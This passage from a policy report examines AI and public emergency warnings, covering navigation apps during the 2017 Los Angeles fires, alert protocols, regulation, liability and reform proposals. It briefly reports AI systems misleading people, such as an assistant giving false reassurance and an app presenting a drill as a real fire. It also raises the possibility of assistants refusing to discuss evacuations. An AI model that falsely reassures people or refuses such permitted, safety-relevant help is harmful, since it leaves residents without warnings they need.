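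Suppose a driver can take either 8 miles of jammed freeway at 10 miles an hour, which takes 48 minutes, or 6 miles of canyon road. On an ordinary morning, traffic on the canyon road moves at 20 miles an hour, so that route takes 18 minutes. Once residents have evacuated because of a fire, the app estimates a speed of 30 miles an hour and a trip of 12 minutes. Unless someone reports the fire or a closure to the app, its route calculation doesn't account for the danger.

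Drivers are also less likely to report a hazard on a road that nobody is using. During the 2017 fires, one Waze user complained that the app wouldn't let him mark a freeway as closed because he wasn't in the area. Such a rule presumably prevents false reports, but it also excludes people who learned about a closure from the news.

### The Los Angeles fires of December 2017

On December 6, 2017, the Skirball Fire closed Interstate 405, a major freeway through Los Angeles. A USA Today reporter used Waze to find another route to the Getty Center museum, and the app gave directions through Bel Air back streets toward the fire. A police officer was turning drivers away at the entrance to the neighborhood. The app showed neither the fire nor the closure, according to KARE 11 (2017), which carried the newspaper's story.

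Other drivers posted similar complaints about Waze, Google Maps and Apple Maps. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) reports that officials at roadblocks had to turn back cars that apps had sent there. According to MyNewsLA, a city councilman's motion said the apps had also caused congestion, a form of convergence, where officials were closing streets.

There is good evidence that apps recommended closed roads, but weaker evidence of how much danger this caused. Jalopnik's *LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps* reports that a police spokeswoman said the department wasn't aware of any specific incidents. The department had first warned drivers against using the apps, but another representative told Slate that it only wanted people in some areas to use them with caution. None of these accounts identifies anyone injured by the fire while following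 an app's route. The roadblocks may have prevented injuries, but they would help less in a fire that spread before police arrived.

Data about the fire reached the apps late or not at all. KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) reports that nobody sent the apps the boundaries of the evacuation zone. The city sent road closures to Waze only after several checks, starting with officers on the ground. These checks help prevent false closures, which could needlessly steer drivers away from an escape route, but they also mean that the app shows a closed road as open for longer.

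Waze said its maps would show burning neighborhoods as off limits within an hour or two, and that the police warning was based on information from Wednesday morning. By Thursday it had marked at least 110 closed road segments and 16 shelters. Carrier Management (2017) puts the number of closed segments at about 150 and reports Waze's explanation that the fires were moving too fast for it to keep up easily.

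### What Google changed

In August 2020, Google, which owns Waze, added wildfire boundaries to Google Maps across the United States after testing the feature in California. Google draws the boundaries from weather satellite data, and the app warns drivers approaching a fire, according to NOAA (2020), the US agency that runs the satellites. According to Google's current help pages, an alert appears when someone selects a route that enters an area affected by a wildfire, flood or earthquake. Users can also report closed roads.

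This corrects one of the main faults of 2017, when drivers saw no sign of a fire. But at launch, Google updated the boundaries only about once an hour, according to Route Fifty's *Google Offering Near Real-Time Maps of Wildfire Boundaries* (2020). The boundaries are also coarse. Google's *SOS Alerts, wildfire estimated impacted areas* lists a resolution of about 4 to 6 kilometers and coverage of large fires only. Four kilometers (2.5 miles) is 25 times the tenth of a mile that a US phone alert may overshoot its target. A boundary that coarse can warn a driver about a fire ahead but can't show which of two neighboring canyon roads is safe.

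A warning also leaves the decision to the driver, who might accept the risk if the app still shows the route as the fastest. Removing the road from the app's routes would be safer for through traffic, but it could trap a resident whose only way out passes the edge of the fire. An app could use the starting point of each trip to separate these cases, offering no routes into a danger area but still showing people inside it how to leave.

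### Missing data and slow retractions

Several of these systems treated missing data as information. The Los Angeles alert went to everyone in the county because it had no outline attached. Waze treated a road as open when the map showed no closure. The weather assistant that Fadurudeen tested described the night as calm when it had no alerts. The safest default depends on the instruction. Alerting software can prompt the sender to confirm that the whole county should get the message, which takes seconds. A navigation app can't have thousands of drivers confirm that a road is open, but it can show them that it has no recent reports from that road.

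Area errors are easier to catch when a message includes the name of the area it applies to. If an alert is sent to the wrong place, a place name in the text can show people that it isn't meant for them. An assistant could also name the zone it has assumed, as in "This applies to Zone A, north of the river," so that a resident of Zone C might notice the mistake.

Staff canceled both official phone alerts within minutes, but corrections were slow to follow. If people in a real evacuation responded as quickly as those in Lim's simulation of a flood alert, a correction as slow as the one in Los Angeles would reach many of them when they were already on the road. A correction sent through the original channel at least has a chance of reaching the same people. Hawaii's first correction was posted on social media, where only people who happened to look could see it.

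Navigation apps can retract advice more easily, because they can change a driver's route during the trip. Most chatbot answers stay on the screen unchanged, and a user who has closed the conversation won't see a later correction unless the developer has built a way to notify her. But a developer that stores conversations could find everyone who received a particular wrong answer and send a correction only to them. Officials have no list of the people who received a Wireless Emergency Alert.

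## Emergency management rules and practice applied to AI

Emergency managers have long dealt with false alerts, alerts sent to the wrong areas and slow corrections, and they have rules to prevent these errors. Most of the binding rules apply to the companies that carry official alerts. Few apply to the officials who write the alerts, and hardly any apply to a company whose chatbot answers questions about them.

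### Permission to send alerts

An agency that wants to use IPAWS, the federal alerting system, first consults its state's representative. FEMA then requires someone at the agency to take an online course of about two hours. The agency must also buy compatible software from a private company, sign an agreement with FEMA, and apply for permission to send specific types of alert in a specific area. A state official has to sign that application, though tribal governments don't need state approval.

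These steps leave a lot out, as Sutton told Congress in December 2025. Only one person has to take the course, and only one has to send a message in a training environment, even if many colleagues can use the system. The agency needs no written procedures, templates or training plan, and nobody has to show that they can write a clear warning.

FEMA also requires each authority to send a practice message every month, and cuts off its live access after it misses three in a row. But FEMA supplies the text, which begins "TEST TEST TEST," and doesn't evaluate any added content or the outline of the target area. An agency can pass every month and still write incomplete alerts, as most did in the decade when only 8.5 percent of alerts had all five elements.

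The FCC makes rules for carriers and broadcasters, and Sutton notes that none of them applies directly to alerting authorities. When the FCC raised the limit on phone alerts from 90 to 360 characters, carriers had to support the longer format, but no authority had to use it. The main proposals in the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026) would also apply to broadcasters and carriers. Broadcasters must already reject internet-delivered alerts with an invalid digital signature, which is meant to prove who sent the message, and would also have to reject alerts with no signature. Carriers would have to give each phone alert the same identifier on every network. The public comment period ended on September 29, 2026.

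IPAWS has no writing standard, so an official can paste a chatbot's draft into the alerting software without breaking one. A standard for the finished text would apply whether an official or a language model wrote it, and FEMA wouldn't have to find out which.

### A second person before sending

After its false missile alert in 2018, Hawaii began requiring two credentialed officers to validate every alert and test, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. It also prepared a template for correcting false alerts. The FCC advised agencies elsewhere to have more than one person validate missile alerts and other alerts that affect much of the population, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. Agencies can get and keep access to IPAWS without following this advice.

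The FCC's Communications Security, Reliability and Interoperability Council, an advisory body, qualified the advice in 2020. It recommended involving a supervisor in the most alarming alerts, but only if this doesn't cause a critical delay. It also suggested that one person prepare the alert while another phones the source to confirm the report. If the report proves wrong after the alert has gone out, the agency retracts the alert.

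A second person helps most when they have information of their own. Suppose a model drafts a warning for people north of a highway when the gas leak is south of it. The message reads as clear and complete, so two people who see only the draft may both miss the error. An approver who also looks at the incident map sees it.

Many agencies don't have a second person to approve alerts. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, by Greenberg and Anderson (2026), cites a national study in which more than half of local emergency management agencies had at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter had no dedicated staff. A small county could arrange for a neighboring county or the state's duty officer to approve alerts by phone. That person would know less about local roads but could still compare the text with a map and ask whether the event is a drill.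 Software could check the draft for a missing time or place, but it shouldn't count as the second person if it relies on the same data as the model that wrote the draft.

### Reading an official alert by machine

An assistant that passes on official alerts has to interpret their labeled fields as well as their wording. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), the version of the standard in use, divides each alert into these fields, some of which determine whether the alert is real, current and meant for a particular resident.

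| Field | Contents | What can go wrong if software ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Actual, Exercise, System, Test or Draft | The assistant reports a drill as a real danger |
| Message type | Alert, Update, Cancel, Ack or Error | The assistant repeats an instruction that officials have changed or withdrawn |
| References | Earlier messages that this one changes | The assistant treats an old alert and its replacement as separate events |
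| Expires | When the information lapses | The assistant presents an old alert as current |
| Area | A place description, often with an outline or code | The assistant applies the alert to the wrong people |

"Ack" and "Error" are replies between computers that accept or reject a message, so they contain nothing for the public.

Suppose the river town's officials send three correct messages: an alert for the east bank at 8:00, an update that adds the west bank at 8:40, and a cancellation at 9:30. A resident of the west bank asks at 9:00 whether she should leave. Software that reads only messages of the type "Alert" finds the one for the east bank and tells her that nothing covers her street. Software that follows the references between messages replaces the alert with the update and finds her address inside the new area. Software that ignores cancellations would still tell her to leave at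 10:00.

Official alerts have a status field that labels exercises, but firefighters talking on a radio channel don't label each sentence as practice, so software that listens to them has to infer it. On January 30, 2026, an app that uses AI to summarize emergency radio traffic told some residents of the Frederick, Colorado, area that firefighters were battling a "commercial blaze" downtown. *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (Fire and Safety Journal Americas, 2026) reports that the fire district later said the app had misinterpreted a training exercise.

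The status label isn't enough by itself to show whether an alert is real. FEMA requires the monthly practice messages to carry the status "Actual" because the training system ignores messages marked "Test" or "Exercise." The practice messages stay inside that closed system, but if a developer connected a product to it by mistake, software that checks only the status field would treat them as real.

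A page where OASIS members discuss the protocol describes the "Cancel" message type as repudiating a false alarm. In practice, an agency may also cancel a warning because the danger has passed. An assistant that tells residents every cancelled warning was a false alarm will sometimes be wrong, and could make them trust the next warning less.

The same command also works differently on phones than on radio and television. According to the FCC's advisory council, an update on phones stops the old message and sends a new one, while a cancellation only stops the broadcast, as in Hawaii in 2018. On radio and television, a cancellation does nothing once a station has aired the alert, and stations treat an update as a new alert. A correction sent through the older broadcast equipment may lose its explanation, so viewers see the same standard text as before and could think the false warning has been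 repeated. The council says the fuller internet version reaches a station first only about half the time.

It therefore recommends canceling a false phone alert at once and then sending a new message that explains the mistake. If an agency's software can send a prepared update with one touch, the first step can both stop the broadcast and tell people that the alert is canceled, but the agency still has to send the full explanation. An assistant connected to the feed could help by telling people about a cancellation that their phones never displayed.

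An AI assistant could also help people who receive an alert meant for somewhere else. In tests the FCC ran with 37 agencies in 2022, more than two-thirds of phones that should have been able to suppress such an alert failed to do so. Some had location services switched off. A resident could give the assistant her address and find out whether she is inside the official alert area.

OASIS also presents the protocol as a template for effective warnings. It has fields for the source, hazard, place, time and guidance, but a sender can leave the guidance field blank, so a message can follow the format and still be a poor warning.

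### Warning standards and AI law

ISO 22322, most recently revised in 2022, is an international guideline for organizations responsible for public warning. It treats monitoring a hazard and disseminating warnings as separate functions. A chatbot that reads a river gauge and then tells a resident to leave does both, with no official in between. The guideline is voluntary, and FEMA's access steps don't mention it, but an agency could require it in a contract.

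The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties, including requirements for testing, record keeping and human oversight, on systems in a list of "high-risk" uses. The list covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, send or prioritize first responders, or sort emergency patients. It has no entry for public warnings, so software that drafts an evacuation order does not have to meet these requirements unless another entry covers it. The entry for safety components in the management of road traffic might cover a system that controls signals during an evacuation, but it is much less likely to cover a chatbot that suggests which road to take.

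This line is hard to justify based on the potential harm, since an error in a warning can affect a whole town. Lawmakers may have assumed that an official would always write the warning.

The duties for listed systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. The postponement does not affect warnings, because they are not on the list.

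Other parts of the Act do apply. Companies must make clear when people are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An agency whose staff check an AI draft can therefore send it without a label. A machine translation published without review would be harder to exempt.

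No US federal law specifically covers the accuracy of a chatbot's disaster advice. General consumer law prohibits deceptive claims, so a company that advertised live official alerts but didn't provide them could face legal action. That law is much harder to use against a company that promises nothing about alerts, like the developer of the assistant in the river town.

### Who is liable for a wrong instruction

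Legal liability for a faulty emergency instruction depends on who gave it. Under a 2006 federal law, wireless carriers that transmit official alerts and meet the law's conditions have protection from lawsuits by their subscribers. A chatbot company isn't a wireless carrier, so it can't count on this protection when it relays the same alert. Public agencies often have immunity for decisions they make in an emergency, but the extent of that immunity varies by state, and it may not cover every mistake in running a website.

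An agency probably can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved a small sum, no injury and no public body, so it is only weak evidence of how a court might treat a state fire agency.

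A central question for a general assistant is whether its answer is a product or merely information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US appeals court refused to hold an encyclopedia's publisher liable after two people used the book to pick mushrooms and became severely ill. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. A specific instruction such as "Drive up Canyon Road now" looks more like a chart, while a general warning such as "floods can rise quickly" looks more like the encyclopedia. Courts have yet to settle whether a chatbot's evacuation advice is a product, or whether the federal law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts covers text that a company's own model generates.

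A new EU directive on product liability explicitly covers software, but it doesn't treat information itself as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

A family would also have to prove that the chatbot's answer caused the harm. If a woman stayed home after a chatbot falsely reassured her, her relatives would need the conversation, the alerts in force at the time, and some evidence that she would otherwise have left. Companies that fear such lawsuits may have their assistants refuse to discuss evacuations, which would also leave people like her without a warning.

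### What emergency managers think and do

Greenberg and Anderson's report comes from the AI for Disasters + Emergencies (AIDE) Initiative, which the Markle Foundation runs with Aspen Digital and RAND. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Aspen Digital held workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organizations. Officials from 14 states, counties, cities and towns named public information and warning as critical more often than any other function. One official said they "will always fail" if they can't warn their citizens correctly.

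Of the 40 uses for AI that participants identified, they most often favored help with making sense of incoming information, rather than with warnings. For warnings, they suggested having AI write a first draft, shorten it, translate it and adapt it to different audiences. One official said her city is building dispatch software to automate notifications that a person has approved.

The AIDE workshops help explain why generative AI is probably in wide use even though, as Bittle reports, most agencies don't permit it. Some participants used a model their employer had approved, while others, or their staff, used personal accounts. Those using personal accounts said they entered only public information, which protects confidential data but doesn't keep a wrong draft from reaching the public. Officials without an approved model worried that less experienced colleagues would miss errors.

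The workshops can't support an estimate of how many agencies allow AI, because they were about adopting it and the participants were not a random sample. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes another set of workshops with American emergency managers, who were similarly cautious about accuracy, overreliance and systems whose reasoning users can't see.

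Greenberg and Anderson list six principles. AI should be centered on people, leave officials accountable for decisions, be open to public scrutiny, scale up without major reengineering, adapt to changing needs, and save time and money. For protective instructions, the principle of keeping a "human in the loop" needs more detail. The phrase could describe an official who checks each place name against a map, or one who approves 40 drafts an hour. Greenberg and Anderson's example is more useful, because it describes a jurisdiction where an experienced planner validates a model's assessment of the jurisdiction's plans. But an agency with one employee may have no such planner, even though it has the most to gain from a faster draft.

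When the experts described how to choose a product, they mentioned performance most often and cost next. The risk of error or misuse ranked 11th of 14 criteria, and reliability, which includes whether the agency can keep working if the technology fails, ranked 12th. Some experts may have counted accuracy as part of performance, but the ranking still looks unwise given the products on sale.

*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,179 AI products from 717 companies. Most of the products stop working when the internet connection fails, as it often does in a disaster. One in five needs another product to function, and 68 percent of the companies don't advertise round-the-clock technical help. Verifiable assurances about AI governance were rare. Jensen and colleagues relied almost entirely on public information, so companies may offer more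 than they advertise, and they didn't test the products' performance. A county buyer comparing products without testing them would face much the same difficulty.

### Controls for each kind of failure

No single control covers every failure described so far. The table pairs nine of them with the evidence for each and its main weakness.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
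| Live official data | False reassurance | In Fadurudeen's replay, adding alerts to the neutral prompt cut false reassurance from 26 of 69 cases to none | The feed may omit an alert, and officials may not have issued one yet |
| Stated time and source | Outdated advice | Indirect: a date let readers see that Ask CAL FIRE's containment figure was old | People may not read it, and instructing a model to disclose what it can't see had little effect |
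| Official orders quoted unaltered | Overcompliance or delay caused by a loose paraphrase | Many people can't tell an evacuation "warning" from an "order," so one changed word matters | The official wording may itself be unclear |
| Approved templates | Missing or invented guidance | Messages from the Warning Lexicon did best in an experiment | A template can't foresee every incident, and someone may fill in a wrong place |
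| Independent testing before purchase | Wrong or unsafe answers | Reporters quickly found faults in Ask CAL FIRE | The company may change the model after the test |
| Drills | Overtrust in drafts, and confusion after a mistake | Training improved emergency managers' test scores, and Hawaii's drills had left out retraction | Staff learn only what they rehearse |
| Fast retraction | False alarms | Indirect: corrections took 38 minutes in Hawaii and about 20 in Los Angeles | Some people will already be on the road |
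| Logs of questions and answers | Errors that nobody reports | Indirect: incident records lack the total number of answers | They reveal harm only afterward, and they contain private details |
| Routes spread across users | Convergence | Traffic simulations | Nobody has tested it with an AI assistant in a real evacuation |

The evidence is strongest for live official data, because an experiment changed only that. The case for drills and logs rests more on common sense. They still take little effort compared with the harm that could follow if nobody knows how to withdraw a chatbot's answer during a fire.

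Quoting an order unaltered may repeat jargon, but explaining it may change its meaning. It seems best for an assistant to show the official text first, followed by an explanation marked as its own. The explanation could draw on an approved list of terms for that county, so that the model doesn't have to infer what "Level 2" requires.

Testing a chatbot before purchase takes more questions than a small team is likely to ask. If the chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 300 varied questions, its true rate of dangerous answers is probably below 1 percent, because at a rate of exactly 1 percent a clean result would occur only about one time in 20. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 questions. A county with one employee can't do this, but a group of states could run one test and share the results. They would have to repeat it after each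 major change to the model, so the contract should require the company to announce such changes.

A useful log would record the question, the answer, the model version, the alerts the model had received and when it had last fetched them. Without the last two, an investigator can't tell whether the model failed to use a warning or never received it. The agency could delete names and exact addresses after a short period and keep the rest.

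Drills should include AI mistakes. A trainer could slip a wrong road into a model's draft and see whether the approver notices. In another exercise, staff could practice withdrawing a chatbot's answer at two in the morning, when the company's engineers are asleep.

### Western Altadena and the cost of waiting

The main objection to human approval is that it takes time. *In Control*, a guide from OnSolve, which sells alerting software, says officials waste time asking the next person for permission to launch an alert. It recommends that agencies authorize everyone in the chain of command, in writing, to send alerts, which is good advice when a tornado is a few minutes away.

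People who say that officials are too slow often have Altadena, California, in mind. The Eaton Fire began near the town shortly after 6 p.m. on January 7, 2025, in extreme winds. Residents east of Lake Avenue received evacuation orders that evening, but those west of it didn't receive theirs until about 3:25 a.m., hours after the first reports of fire there. Nearly all of the fire's 19 known deaths were in western Altadena. *No Warning* (Curry and McKinney, 2026) uses the Eaton and Palisades fires to argue that a fragmented, locally run alerting system failed to deliver timely evacuation alerts despite advance warnings.

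Removing a second approval would have done little to speed up the evacuation order for western Altadena. The independent review that Los Angeles County commissioned reported that at around midnight, fire staff suggested evacuating communities farther west. The order came more than three hours later. A two-minute check of the text by a second person would have been about 1 percent of that delay. The delay occurred before anyone had a message to approve, while officials were working out where the fire was going and who should leave.

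AI might have helped at that earlier stage by placing emergency calls on a map, showing that reports of fire were coming from a zone with no order, and preparing an order for an official to sign. This fits what the AIDE participants most wanted from AI. But it is speculation to say that it would have led to an earlier order. The commanders already had a suggestion from their own staff, and a software warning, like that suggestion, might have been just one of many things they had to deal with that night.

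How much a two-minute delay for approval matters depends on the hazard. Two minutes are a small part of the three hours that western Altadena lost, but they are 13 percent of a 15-minute flash flood warning and far longer than most earthquake warnings. An agency could therefore decide in advance that, during a flash flood, the originator sends the alert alone if the second person doesn't answer within two minutes. For a hurricane evacuation two days ahead, it could always require the second person's approval.

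One person should be able to stop the broadcast of an alert that looks false, because delay lets the error spread. But it should take two people to tell the public that they are safe, because a mistaken all-clear can send them back toward the hazard.

### Drafting, relaying or advising

People who accept some role for AI in warnings disagree about how far it should go. Some think AI should only draft messages for officials. Others would let it relay official orders to residents who ask, but add nothing. The most ambitious proposal is to let it tailor instructions to each person's house, health and car.

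The advantage of limiting AI to drafting is that an accountable person decides on every instruction. This limit suits official alerts well, and an agency can enforce it through its own procedures. It can't govern general assistants, because residents will ask them for advice anyway. A chatbot that refuses to answer avoids giving wrong advice, but it also fails to tell residents about a flood warning.

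An assistant that only relays orders could have told the woman in the river town about that warning. It could look up her zone and quote the order for it, which would help people who misread the official map. It would also contradict officials less often than an assistant that makes its own judgments.

An assistant that faithfully relays official orders can give false reassurance when officials are late to issue them, as happened in western Altadena. If a resident there had asked at 1 a.m. whether she had to leave, the assistant would have correctly told her that no order covered her zone. Even with smoke in the street, she might have taken that as permission to stay. An assistant could reduce the risk by adding facts, for example that the zone across Lake Avenue is under an order and that people have reported fire nearby. It could also pass on the standard official advice that people who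 feel threatened should leave without waiting for an order.

Personal instructions look most attractive in the same situation. An assistant with good data on the fire might have told her to leave at midnight. But Altadena was chosen as an example with hindsight. Suppose 20 zones near a group of fires have no evacuation order, and each has a 5 percent chance of burning that night. In the earlier invented example, healthy people should leave when the chance of the hazard exceeds 1 percent. If that threshold applied here, the assistant would be right to tell healthy residents of all 20 zones to leave, even though on average only one zone would burn. If they all left at once, they could block the road for people in that zone.

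Personal advice also depends most heavily on current data, as the example of the frail residents showed, and officials can't correct instructions they never see. It would be safer to let an assistant personalize *how* people follow an official instruction than *whether* they follow it. It could help them find an open road, pack their medicine or arrange a ride. Where officials haven't yet given an instruction, it could present the facts and let people decide.

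A rule that an assistant may urge more caution than officials do, but never less, works for a flood or a fire, where leaving early is usually the cautious choice. It fails for a chemical leak, where someone who leaves may drive into the gas. A better rule is never to contradict an active official instruction, but the instruction may be wrong. A resident who can see flames on her only road out should not follow an order to drive along it. An assistant should tell her to trust what she can see over what it has read, and to call emergency services.

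Current evidence supports having AI assistants relay official orders rather than give personal advice, but new evidence could change that. Researchers could compare personal advice with official orders alone in drills and simulated evacuations, measuring blocked roads as well as individual outcomes. If personal advice did better even with delayed data and many users, the case for limiting assistants to relaying orders would be much weaker.

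### Proposals for reform

Sutton recommended three things to Congress: funding for research, especially on how to reach people with disabilities and people who face language barriers; national standards for warning messages, with training for everyone who uses IPAWS; and a requirement that alerting software prompt writers for complete messages. She argues that prompts would improve messages even if writers could ignore them.

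The software requirement would be the easiest to extend to AI. Companies already sell alerting products with drafting assistants, and the same prompt could have the official confirm the place, time and action separately before sending. This would draw attention to details that officials can overlook when a draft reads well. Officials can start clicking through a prompt without reading it if it appears on every message, so the designers would have to test whether officials still read it after a month.

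*Local Officials Have a Powerful Tool to Warn Residents of Emergencies* (Hawes, 2025) reported in August 2025 that Representative Kevin Mullin of California was drafting a bill to authorize $30 million a year for ten years for some of this work, and that he expected to introduce it within days. FEMA would use the money to help authorities with live tests, field training and community exercises, and would develop measures of how well alerts work. Mullin also supports basic operating procedures and message templates. The bill had not changed the rules by December 2025, when Sutton told Congress that authorities still did not have to follow evidence-based practice.

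The FCC counts more than 2,000 alerting authorities, so an even split would give each less than $15,000 a year. That could pay for a course and an exercise, but not for a second employee. Agencies could do more with the money by sharing services. Jensen and colleagues propose a national center that would independently evaluate AI products and supply template contracts to agencies that can't write their own. They also want funding to study whether language models can support emergency management tasks effectively, which suggests that little is known about how well products already on sale do this.

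The FCC's proposed universal identifier for alerts could help AI systems as well as phones. If the identifier appeared in the public feed, an assistant could show it beside a quoted order, and a resident or reporter could look up the original. Software could also use it to find every answer based on an alert that officials later withdrew.

None of these proposals would bind the developer of a general assistant that has no connection to official alerts. FEMA has some influence over developers that want its alert feed, because they have to sign an agreement to use it. It could add conditions to the agreement, such as ignoring test messages, showing each alert's time and source, and acting on cancellations within a minute. But if the conditions are too demanding, a developer can do without the feed, and its assistant will go on answering weather questions without access to the warnings.
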